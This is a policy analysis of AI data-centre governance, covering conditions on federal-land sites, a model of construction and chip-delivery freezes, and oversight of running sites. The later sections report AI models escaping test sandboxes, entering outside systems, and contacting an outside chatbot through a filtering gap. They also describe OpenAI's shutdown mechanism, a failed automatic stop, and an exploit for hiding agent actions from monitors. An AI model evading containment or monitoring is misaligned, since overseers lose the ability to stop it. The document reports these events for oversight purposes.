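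The proposed "compute coalition" would be a network of countries with no formal organisation. Members would speed up reviews of each other's investments, recognise each other's safety tests and agree on common rules for transparency and outside testing. They might also get easier access to American chips. Common rules would make it harder for a developer to play one country off against another. But the coalition is also meant to keep democracies ahead of China, and a member that fears China will get ahead may be reluctant to slow down a project over a failed test.

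The AI Now Institute would prefer to keep data centres off federal land. If that proves impossible, it asks Congress, in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, to require public ownership and reserve the sites for public research. The data centres would have to run on renewable energy at all hours, without diesel generators even for emergencies. Projects that draw on local water or regional power lines would need state and local approval, and operators would pay the equivalent of the local taxes from which federal land is exempt.

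These terms would protect residents better than any of the other designs, but a private developer would gain almost nothing from them. It could not own the data centre and would lose the zoning exemption that makes federal land attractive. The result would be a public research programme, which may be worthwhile but would give the government no influence over companies that build elsewhere.

The designs compare as follows:

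| Design | What the government offers | What it asks for | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special compute zones | Land, permits, loans, priority for equipment | Strong security, screening of staff | Defence and intelligence agencies, partly through mock attacks | Perhaps repayment of public money, as under the CHIPS Act |
| January 2025 order | Leases on federal land, a route to permits | Security, model evaluations, clean power, investor reports | AI Safety Institute, Defense and Energy departments | Left to the leases |
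| July 2025 order | Land, finance, shorter reviews | A minimum size or investment, or another ground for qualifying | Departments decide who qualifies | No penalty in the order |
| Energy Department sites | Land with existing power infrastructure | At Portsmouth, payment for power lines | The department, as landlord | Depends on the lease |
| Compute coalition | Fast lanes, quicker investment reviews, perhaps chips | Clean power or grid payments, common testing rules | National authorities | Left to each country |
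| AI Now's conditions | Use of federal land | Public ownership, renewable power, monthly reports | State and local authorities, a federal monitoring agency | Refusal of approval, or enforcement by the agency |

Most of these designs are weakest in how they handle a breach. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, lets the Commerce Department take back money from a company that breaks its security conditions. But a government cannot take back the time a developer gains from faster approval, and once a campus has opened six months early, the developer has received most of what it bargained for. The contract could instead set a penalty equal to the value of the time saved, which would be about $3.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus.

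### When speed stops being scarce

A fast lane is only valuable while the ordinary route is slow. Suppose it saves a 100-megawatt site 12 months, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at $543 million. If a general reform then removes nine of those months for everyone, the fast lane saves only three and is worth $178 million. Their paper recommends both fast lanes and a general reform of grid queues, but the reform would make the fast lanes less valuable. Trump's order already offers shorter reviews to almost any large project, and the Act of December 2026 should eventually speed up grid connections for all. A government that wants to offer faster approval in exchange for safety conditions should therefore do so before it speeds up approval for everyone.

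Developers can also save time by paying for their own power supply instead of accepting a government's conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site with its own gas power opens after about 18 months, compared with 30 for one that waits for the grid. Newkirk and colleagues looked at solar panels with batteries, which they expect to take two years. The electricity usually costs more than grid power, but once they count the computing lost to delays, an efficient solar design is the cheapest option in 85 percent of the locations they studied. If gas plants took three years to build instead of four, that share would fall to about 55 percent. Solar power needs a lot of land, however, so a government that owns land could still offer it in exchange for conditions.

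The companies that most need oversight may be the ones that decline faster approval. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and could keep its most sensitive work at sites with no special conditions. Biden's order would have covered only models that a company developed, ran or stored on federal land, so it could have trained a risky model elsewhere. A better agreement would cover every frontier model the company trains, at any site. The government would have to offer more in return, perhaps fast permits for several sites.

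Conditions can also go out of date. A company that signs a lease in 2026 may open its campus in 2028 and train models there that officials didn't foresee when they wrote the tests. The Institute for Progress listed seven existing security standards and said that even together they would not be enough against the most capable attackers. A lease could require the company to follow whatever standard is current, but lenders dislike unpredictable costs. One compromise is to fix the conditions for a few years and revise them whenever the company starts a new phase or replaces its chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are replaced every four years.

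Developers have their own reason to want a firm contract. Biden's order lasted six months, so a company that had planned around it would have lost the promised sites and the timetable. A signed lease binds the next administration much more firmly than an order does, so a developer can more easily accept duties that last as long as the site.

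## How soon a halt would slow AI development

Some people want governments to stop the construction of AI data centres outright instead of bargaining over conditions. A large campus takes about two years to build, so if a government banned new construction, projects that had already begun would keep opening for about two more years. This lead time gives governments notice of new capacity, but it also delays the effect of a ban.

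### A simple model of a freeze

Suppose that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every T months, and that governments freeze some step in the supply for M months. The freeze affects only capacity that would have opened at least L months after it began. Capacity therefore follows its usual trend until month L, stays flat for M months and then grows again at the old rate. From month L + M onwards, its share of the trend is:

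2^(−M/T)

For a freeze on breaking ground, L is about 24 months. The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI. If T is also 10 months and the freeze lasts 12 months, capacity grows for two years as it would have without the freeze, then stands still for a year. At the end of that year, it is 44 percent of what it would have been.

A freeze on chip deliveries works much sooner, since a chip usually starts work about three months after its sale. The table compares the two, with today's capacity as 1:

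| Month | No freeze | Freeze on breaking ground (L = 24) | Freeze on chip deliveries (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 36 | 12.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 27.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

By month 36, both freezes have put the world a year behind the trend, where it stays. The chip freeze reaches that point 21 months before the construction freeze does. Under the construction freeze, capacity grows more than fivefold before the freeze has any effect, which is a serious weakness if dangerous models could appear within two years.

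The effect of a freeze depends on how fast computing capacity is growing. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity worldwide has doubled every nine months. At that pace, a one-year freeze leaves capacity at 40 percent of the level it would have reached on trend. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and at that pace the figure is 30 percent.

Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown faster than their power because newer chips do more work per watt. The two records imply that work per watt has risen about 43 percent a year. If owners could replace all the chips at existing sites, a one-year freeze on new sites would leave the largest sites with 44 percent of the computing capacity they would have had on trend. If the freeze also stopped upgrades, as the Sanders bill would, they would have 30 percent.

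### Exemptions, moves abroad and faster building

The model already lets sites under construction open on time. A freeze might also exempt projects that only have a permit, and some developers would build elsewhere. If a share e of the blocked growth goes ahead anyway, capacity at the end of the freeze is this share of the trend:

e + (1 − e) × 2^(−M/T)

If a quarter of the growth escapes the halt, capacity falls to 58 percent of the trend instead of 44, and if half escapes, it falls only to 72 percent. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that moratoria will not slow projects already under way. That is true for the first two years. A long public debate would also let more developers break ground before the freeze.

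The United States had about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. If it alone froze construction and none of the blocked capacity moved abroad, the world's compute would end up at 58 percent of the trend. If half of the blocked capacity moved abroad, the figure would be 79 percent. Both figures assume that new capacity would otherwise be divided among countries in the same proportions as compute was in 2025.

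Even during a short freeze, developers could finish sooner by moving abroad. A project approved in the United Arab Emirates takes about 22 months, while one that waits out a 12-month American freeze takes 36. Since delay costs developers so much, many would probably consider moving. *Resolved*, a guide for debaters, predicts that a federal moratorium would relocate most of the largest sites and lead developers to build more small ones. The United States could limit relocation by refusing to export the chips.

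Developers can also prepare during a freeze on breaking ground. They can still order transformers and wait for a grid connection, so where those are the slowest steps, the freeze may cause no delay. Many projects are late anyway. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate expected delays at up to half of the projects due that year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no signs of construction, although a typical site takes 12 to 18 months to build. A freeze would partly overlap with these delays, so it would set those projects back by less than its full length.

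Companies could make up almost all the time lost to a freeze on chip deliveries if they prepared for its end. If the factories kept running, chip makers would have a year's output in storage when the freeze ended, and the buildings would be ready. In the table, capacity could then jump from 1.2 to about 2.8 as soon as the owners had installed the chips. A year's growth would arrive within a few months, which might be harder to manage than the usual pace. To make the delay last, governments would also have to limit chip production.

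After a construction freeze, catching up takes longer. If capacity afterwards doubles every T′ months instead of every T, the time it needs to return to the old trend is:

M × T′ / (T − T′)

If the doubling time fell from ten months to nine after a one-year freeze, the industry would need nine years to make up for the freeze, or 28 months if the doubling time fell to seven months. One company can build very quickly, as xAI did in Memphis, but companies across the industry would be competing for the same turbines and memory chips.

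### From compute to capability

AI models could improve during a freeze even if total compute did not grow, because existing sites would keep running and their owners could change what they use them for. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for less than half of spending on research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the final run took only about 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments.

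A developer in this position could raise the final training run's share of its compute from 10 to 30 percent. That would triple the run's compute, more than making up for the 2.3-fold growth lost to a one-year freeze, and would cut the compute for experiments by less than a quarter. But a company can make such a shift only once or twice.

An AI company could also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. Some of the remainder paid for chips that served customers. Moving those chips to research would reduce the company's revenue, and it would need revenue or new investment to keep operating.

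Better algorithms are the other source of progress. Researchers measure them by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same result. Multiplying this efficiency by the actual compute gives "effective compute". If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year while compute grows 2.3-fold, effective compute grows almost sevenfold. During a freeze, only the gain from algorithms remains, so effective compute grows threefold.

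Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain that range from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold for the whole process. They use threefold in their own calculation. The table shows how many months of progress a one-year freeze would cost if the normal gain is threefold or tenfold:

| Algorithms during the freeze | Loss if they normally improve threefold a year | Loss if they normally improve tenfold a year |
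|---|---|---|
| Improve as fast as before | 5 months | 3 months |
| Improve half as fast | 9 months | 8 months |
| Stop improving | 12 months | 12 months |

If governments stopped new construction for a year from January 2027, AI development would lose between 3 and 12 months of progress in 2029. Shifting chips from experiments to training could reduce or postpone the loss. The size of the loss depends mostly on whether algorithms keep improving when compute stops growing.

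### Do better algorithms need more compute?

There is good evidence that some of them do. By one widely used estimate, algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain by removing individual improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

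Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

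On this evidence, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute and would stop during a freeze. But the experiments extrapolate from models with at most 29 million parameters to models thousands of times larger, and they leave out most improvements in data.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, developers would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. A freeze would then redirect research as well as slow it.

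Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the strongest assumption in favour of a freeze, which is that compute for experiments is the only input that limits progress in algorithms. They measure AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, and A improves at a rate that depends on experimental compute E:

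Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times E's rate. Because the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

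To test this, Whitfill and colleagues examined two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation within each family and test. The researchers then applied their model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI agents would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 without it. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

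Even under this assumption, a one-year freeze would delay AI by at most a year in the long run, because compute would end up a year behind, and algorithms with it. The delay would build up gradually, since algorithms take some months to adjust to slower growth in experiments. The test with Llama and Qwen supports only the first equation and provides little evidence on whether researchers can do without more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a study of that question as inconclusive.

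If AI does more of the research itself, AI progress could continue without growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate even with compute and human staff frozen if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capability made research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported becoming about four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points, which works out to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is an overestimate, but they expect the figure to rise.

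There are also signs of a limit. In an experiment in the same paper, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but had nearly stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding more. Using AI for research also takes chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

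When a freeze on compute growth starts may matter more than how long it lasts. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to take over all coding at an AI company. In one run of the model, this happens in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If growth stops for good at the start of 2027, it happens in 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it happens in March 2031, about a year later than without a freeze, because by 2029 the companies have almost all the compute they need.

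A ban on new construction that began in January 2027 would not stop growth until 2029, so the shorter delay applies, and the actual delay may be shorter still. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 the project's forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a construction ban would come too late to delay this milestone, and only a freeze on chips or on the use of existing sites could do so.

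### How quickly others could catch up

A pause by the leading developers gives others time to catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, calculates how long that would take, using an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to reach the point where the leader had stopped. A developer with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the 27 months could be anything from 17 to 47.

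Carlsmith's calculation applies to a leader that stops improving its models. Under a freeze on data centres, the leaders would keep using far more chips than anyone else to look for better algorithms, so their rivals would catch up more slowly. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

Epoch AI argues that copying the leaders helps, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that knew immediately how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep improving theirs during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot just copy what others have found.

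### Are moratoria a good way to make AI safer?

Soon after Senator Sanders announced his bill in March 2026, some people who share his fear of dangerous AI opposed it. They argued that even a year's freeze would delay the most advanced AI by only months, that it would not slow China, and that it would tie AI safety to left-wing politics and to weak arguments about water and energy. They preferred a treaty against superintelligence, with international monitoring of data centres.

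The model supports their first point for a one-year freeze, but a longer freeze is different. After three years without growth, compute would be at 8 percent of its trend level, and developers would already have used up what they could gain by moving chips from experiments to training. The Sanders bill has no end date, so the freeze could in principle last that long, though companies and investors would press hard to end a freeze with such large effects.

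Opponents in both parties have argued that a pause would help China. David Sacks accused the bill's supporters of "stopping progress completely so China wins the AI race", according to *The AI Infrastructure Clash*, a newsletter. The Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with the interior secretary that a pause would be waving a "surrender flag".

A short freeze would leave the United States well ahead in hardware. If Colossus 2 did not expand for a year while Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia kept doubling every ten months, the Huawei site would grow from 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity to 16 percent. Matching Colossus 2 would take a little over three years, and shortages of advanced chips make it doubtful that Huawei could keep up that pace. The objection is therefore weak against a one-year freeze but much stronger against one long enough to slow AI substantially.

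Carlsmith thinks that people give up on cooperation with China too quickly. In his illustration, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that believed these numbers would rush if its rival were rushing, but it would hold back if its rival did, because rushing would then add 40 percentage points of risk. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush in any case. Each side would also need to see that the other had stopped, and secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a large building site.

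The warning about partisan politics looks weaker than it did in March. In July, 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters told the pollster Quinnipiac that they opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). The governor who paused grid connections in Texas is a Republican. However, most of this opposition is about electricity bills, water and noise. We cannot infer from it whether voters would accept a long national freeze because of dangerous AI, or whether they would still want one if developers paid all the local costs.

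Another objection is that much of the progress in AI now comes from the software around a model, such as tools that let it write files, run tests and check its own work. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer. Two independent attempts raise the success rate to 75 percent, and three raise it to 88 percent, without a new model or a new site. But every attempt uses computing time, so a freeze would make such methods more expensive as demand grew. The objection gives good reason to expect AI agents to become more useful during a freeze, but it does not show that a freeze would have no effect.

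*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, opposes moratoria. It calls them a tempting shortcut and argues that they would probably increase the concentration of wealth they are meant to stop. The model partly supports this. A freeze on construction leaves existing chips where they are and makes them scarcer, so the companies that own most of them could charge more, and new competitors would have nowhere to put their own chips.

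Jacobin wants democratic oversight of how AI develops. That would deal more directly than a freeze with who controls AI and who profits from it, but a law as slow as the European Union's AI Act would take more than three years. A freeze on breaking ground would not slow AI development for the first two of those years, which limits how much time it could give legislators to catch up.

Carlsmith wants governments to build "the brakes", meaning the ability to slow AI down if evidence of danger becomes stronger, but he does not argue for an immediate halt. During a year's delay, people would die whom safe, advanced AI might have saved, and other catastrophes could happen. He puts these risks at roughly 0.75 percent a year for an individual and 0.1 percent for humanity, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few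 years of a pause would easily achieve this, provided researchers used them to make AI safer. The researchers would also need chips, since he expects AI to do much of that work.

He also thinks a pause could do harm. A government or alliance strong enough to enforce it worldwide could abuse that power, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. Methods discovered during the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability once compute started growing again. He thinks controls on compute could hold for at least a few years, but probably not for decades, because algorithms would keep improving.

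The freeze model strengthens the case for preparing early, especially for preparing controls on chip deliveries. If a government waited for clear evidence of danger and then banned new construction, compute would grow fivefold before the ban had any effect. If it controlled chip deliveries instead, the growth would be about 20 percent. To use that control at short notice, the government would need a law that covers domestic sales, a record of who is buying the chips, and an agreement with the other countries that make them. All of these could take years to put in place.

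## What oversight remains once a site is running

Even a complete freeze on chip deliveries would leave the existing chips running, and companies will train their next models on those. Once a site is running, an authority can still restrict a model that runs there, require the operator to report what the chips do, or order the operator to stop a particular job (a task that software assigns to a group of chips).

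### The same chips can do different work

The main argument for acting once a data centre is running is that its purpose can change after approval. An operator can use the same chips to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or run ordinary cloud services, and can switch between these uses in software. Meta's Prometheus, for example, began as an ordinary data centre. A developer could truthfully tell a planning board that a site will serve cloud customers, then train a frontier model there two years later.

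Rules at the permit stage therefore have to either rely on what developers announce or cover every large site, including many that will never train a frontier model. Once a site is running, oversight can be based on the work it does and on evidence that doesn't exist earlier, such as how a model behaves in tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. A zoning board or utility could not have foreseen these incidents from a site plan.

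### Sunk costs, dependence and copies

By the time a one-gigawatt campus is running, its owners have spent about $44 billion on it. If the chips last four years, its $30 billion of computing hardware loses about $20 million in value every day, whether or not anyone uses it. An official who wants to close the site has to justify that loss, perhaps in court.

Sunk costs weaken the operator's position too. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A foreign company can demand good terms before it opens a mine, but it cannot move the mine afterwards, so the host government can ask for more. A developer can likewise threaten to build a planned data centre in another state, but it cannot move a finished one, and it would rather accept inspections than leave the chips idle. Sunk costs therefore make it harder to close a site but easier to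 impose conditions short of closure. If a government exploits this too often, investors will want firmer guarantees before they build the next site.

Users' dependence is a problem mainly for models already on sale, because training runs and unreleased models have no customers. In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Customers could keep using the older models. Withdrawing Astra after businesses had built it into their products would have been much more disruptive.

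The most serious objection to acting late is that a trained model can be copied. If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each takes up one byte, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Stopping the original site achieves little once the copy is running elsewhere. For a dangerous model, the commitment point is therefore the moment when a copy leaves the developer's control, whether someone steals it or the developer publishes it.

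### Reporting clusters and training runs

President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on any computing cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had fast enough connections between its machines and could perform 10^20 operations a second. It also required reports on training any model that used more than 10^26 operations in total, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

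The number of operations in a training run is roughly:

C = N × s × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed reached in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, so a cluster at the threshold had about 100,000 of them. At 40 percent of top speed, a training run on that cluster would pass the general threshold for models after 29 days and the biological one after 42 minutes. Reports made after the fact would therefore often come too late. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

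A register of clusters would still help an authority decide where to send inspectors, but it would not show what the chips were doing on a given day.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

Companies that rent out chips know more about how those chips are used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving these compute providers duties similar to those of banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. The providers would protect models from theft, record who used how much compute, verify what customers told them and refuse service to those who broke the rules.

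To bill their customers, providers already collect much of the information that oversight requires. Heim and colleagues concluded that this information was probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from running trained models for users, and to estimate how much compute a job had used. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot check what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

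Since 2024, training has become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. During the attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers, so OpenAI's *Control Room* counts this part of training as inference, the term for running a model. A provider that looks only for the classic pattern of a training run, in which thousands of chips work in step for weeks, could miss some of the most important training.

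A developer can also split its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted the same rules to cover internal use, but an outside party would then need to check the records. A provider such as Oracle is separate from its tenant, OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's payments, so it has little reason to report it.

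Governments have adopted only parts of this scheme. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to make providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down their computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The closest American equivalent now is the November 2026 export rule on Chinese customers, which does not cover an American company training a dangerous model.

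### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union regulates developers of AI models, wherever their chips are. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

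The AI Act applies its strictest duties to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The 100,000-chip cluster described above would pass that threshold in about three days. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold or after they learn that it will, so a short training run could end before the Commission is notified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the Act, also depends on legal compute thresholds, so reliable records of compute matter for enforcement.

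These powers may soon have their first large test. In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had entered other organisations' systems. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the office was planning to open formal investigations as early as December (*Two American AI companies face formal EU investigation*, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

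Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test met that description once the model reached another company's computers. The companies could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, not accidents. If the companies are right, the Commission has little power over a model before it goes on the market, when stopping it would inconvenience the fewest people.

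Even if the Commission wins that argument, it cannot shut down a data centre in Texas. It can threaten the developer's European sales, which matters a great deal to a company that sells worldwide but much less if the company keeps its most dangerous model for internal use. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual sales is $1.5 billion. By the estimate used earlier, a delay of about two and a half months at a one-gigawatt campus costs the same amount.

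### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

An incident at OpenAI shows how quickly a developer can stop its own work. On 20 September one of its research models, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

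OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It told a team of AI agents to try to break out of its test environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (software meant to seal a program off from the rest of the computer) and found new routes to the internet. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training without live internet access. It did not continue the run that had escaped, but planned to start a new one.

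This was at least the second such pause in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). So a developer can stop one job, one kind of training or all frontier research without its customers noticing much.

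The pauses were also cheap compared with construction delays. At $2.40 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost about $63 million. The actual cost may have been lower, because OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work.

By November, the company had a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes it as one of several safeguards, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *OpenAI deploys the "Control Room" control system*, explains how it works:

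1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and finds a problem.
2. The monitor sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software refuses, so the model can do nothing more.

The last two steps take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again.

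This mechanism stops a model from acting, which is what matters when an agent is breaking into a website. It may be less suited to stopping a model from becoming more capable. In the first stage of training, a model learns from existing text and does not need to produce output for a task, so refusing requests for output would not interrupt it. To halt this stage, an authority would have to make the operator withdraw the chips from the training run.

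### Could a government order the same?

The US government has no general power to order a developer to stop a training run. Its reviews of new models are voluntary, and it had not published their details by August, as Axios reported. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

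Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive in January. California may act separately. China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the 2024 bill, told state agencies to advance plans for an emergency shutdown of advanced models.

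Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This objection is strong for a model that hospitals and banks use, but weaker for a research run, because an official could stop the run using its job number and the government could repay the cost of a false alarm.

A government would probably lose more time finding out about a problem than stopping it:

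| What happened or would happen | Time |
|---|---|
| Control Room stops a job after the decision to do so | Up to 35 seconds |
| OpenAI's staff stopped the September run by hand | Almost 3 hours after the escape |
| OpenAI told Australian authorities about a June breach of a government website | About 3 months |
| The European Commission opens a formal investigation of incidents disclosed in July | At least 5 months |
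| A ban on new construction begins to slow the growth of compute | About 2 years |

A legal duty to report serious incidents within hours would therefore save more time than a faster shutoff switch. Officials would also need staff who could assess the reports. OpenAI expects its own teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, and a government could require the same of every developer. The company would then stop the job before making its case to officials.

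Antitrust law gives companies a reason to prefer a government order that applies to all of them. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. Such an order would also keep a cautious company from falling behind its domestic rivals.

Verifying a pause in training is harder than ordering one. OpenAI kept serving customers in September, so its data centres continued to draw power, and satellite images could not have shown whether frontier training had stopped. An inspector would need records of individual computing jobs and some assurance that the developer had not moved the work to another site. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review of OpenAI's internal systems by two outside groups, METR and Redwood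 Research. They found an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Outsiders can evidently find weaknesses if a company gives them access, but here they depended on OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI decided when to end its own pause. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A regulator could put this into practice by requiring developers to submit the documents before restarting a paused run.

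Giving officials a direct connection to a system like Control Room would be risky. Because the system stops everything when it fails, anyone who broke into the connection could halt all of a company's research, as could a thief with the keys to licensed chips. It would be safer for an official to order the company to stop and for an inspector to check that it had. Cutting the power would be the last resort if the company refused.

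### What to arrange during construction

Some of what inspectors need is software, which an operator can add later. OpenAI announced Control Room about seven weeks after its automatic shutdown failed, though it may have started work on it earlier. Other preparations involve wiring, network equipment or contracts, and these are much easier to arrange before the site opens:

| Need | Arrange during construction | Can follow later |
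|---|---|---|
| Metering | Separate power meters and network counters for each large cluster | Software that estimates the compute used |
| Logging | Storage that neither staff nor AI models can alter | The list of what to record |
| Protection against copying | Few outside connections, each with a limit on outgoing data | The exact limits |
| Access for inspectors | A right of entry in the lease or permit, a secure room for reading records | The choice of inspectors |
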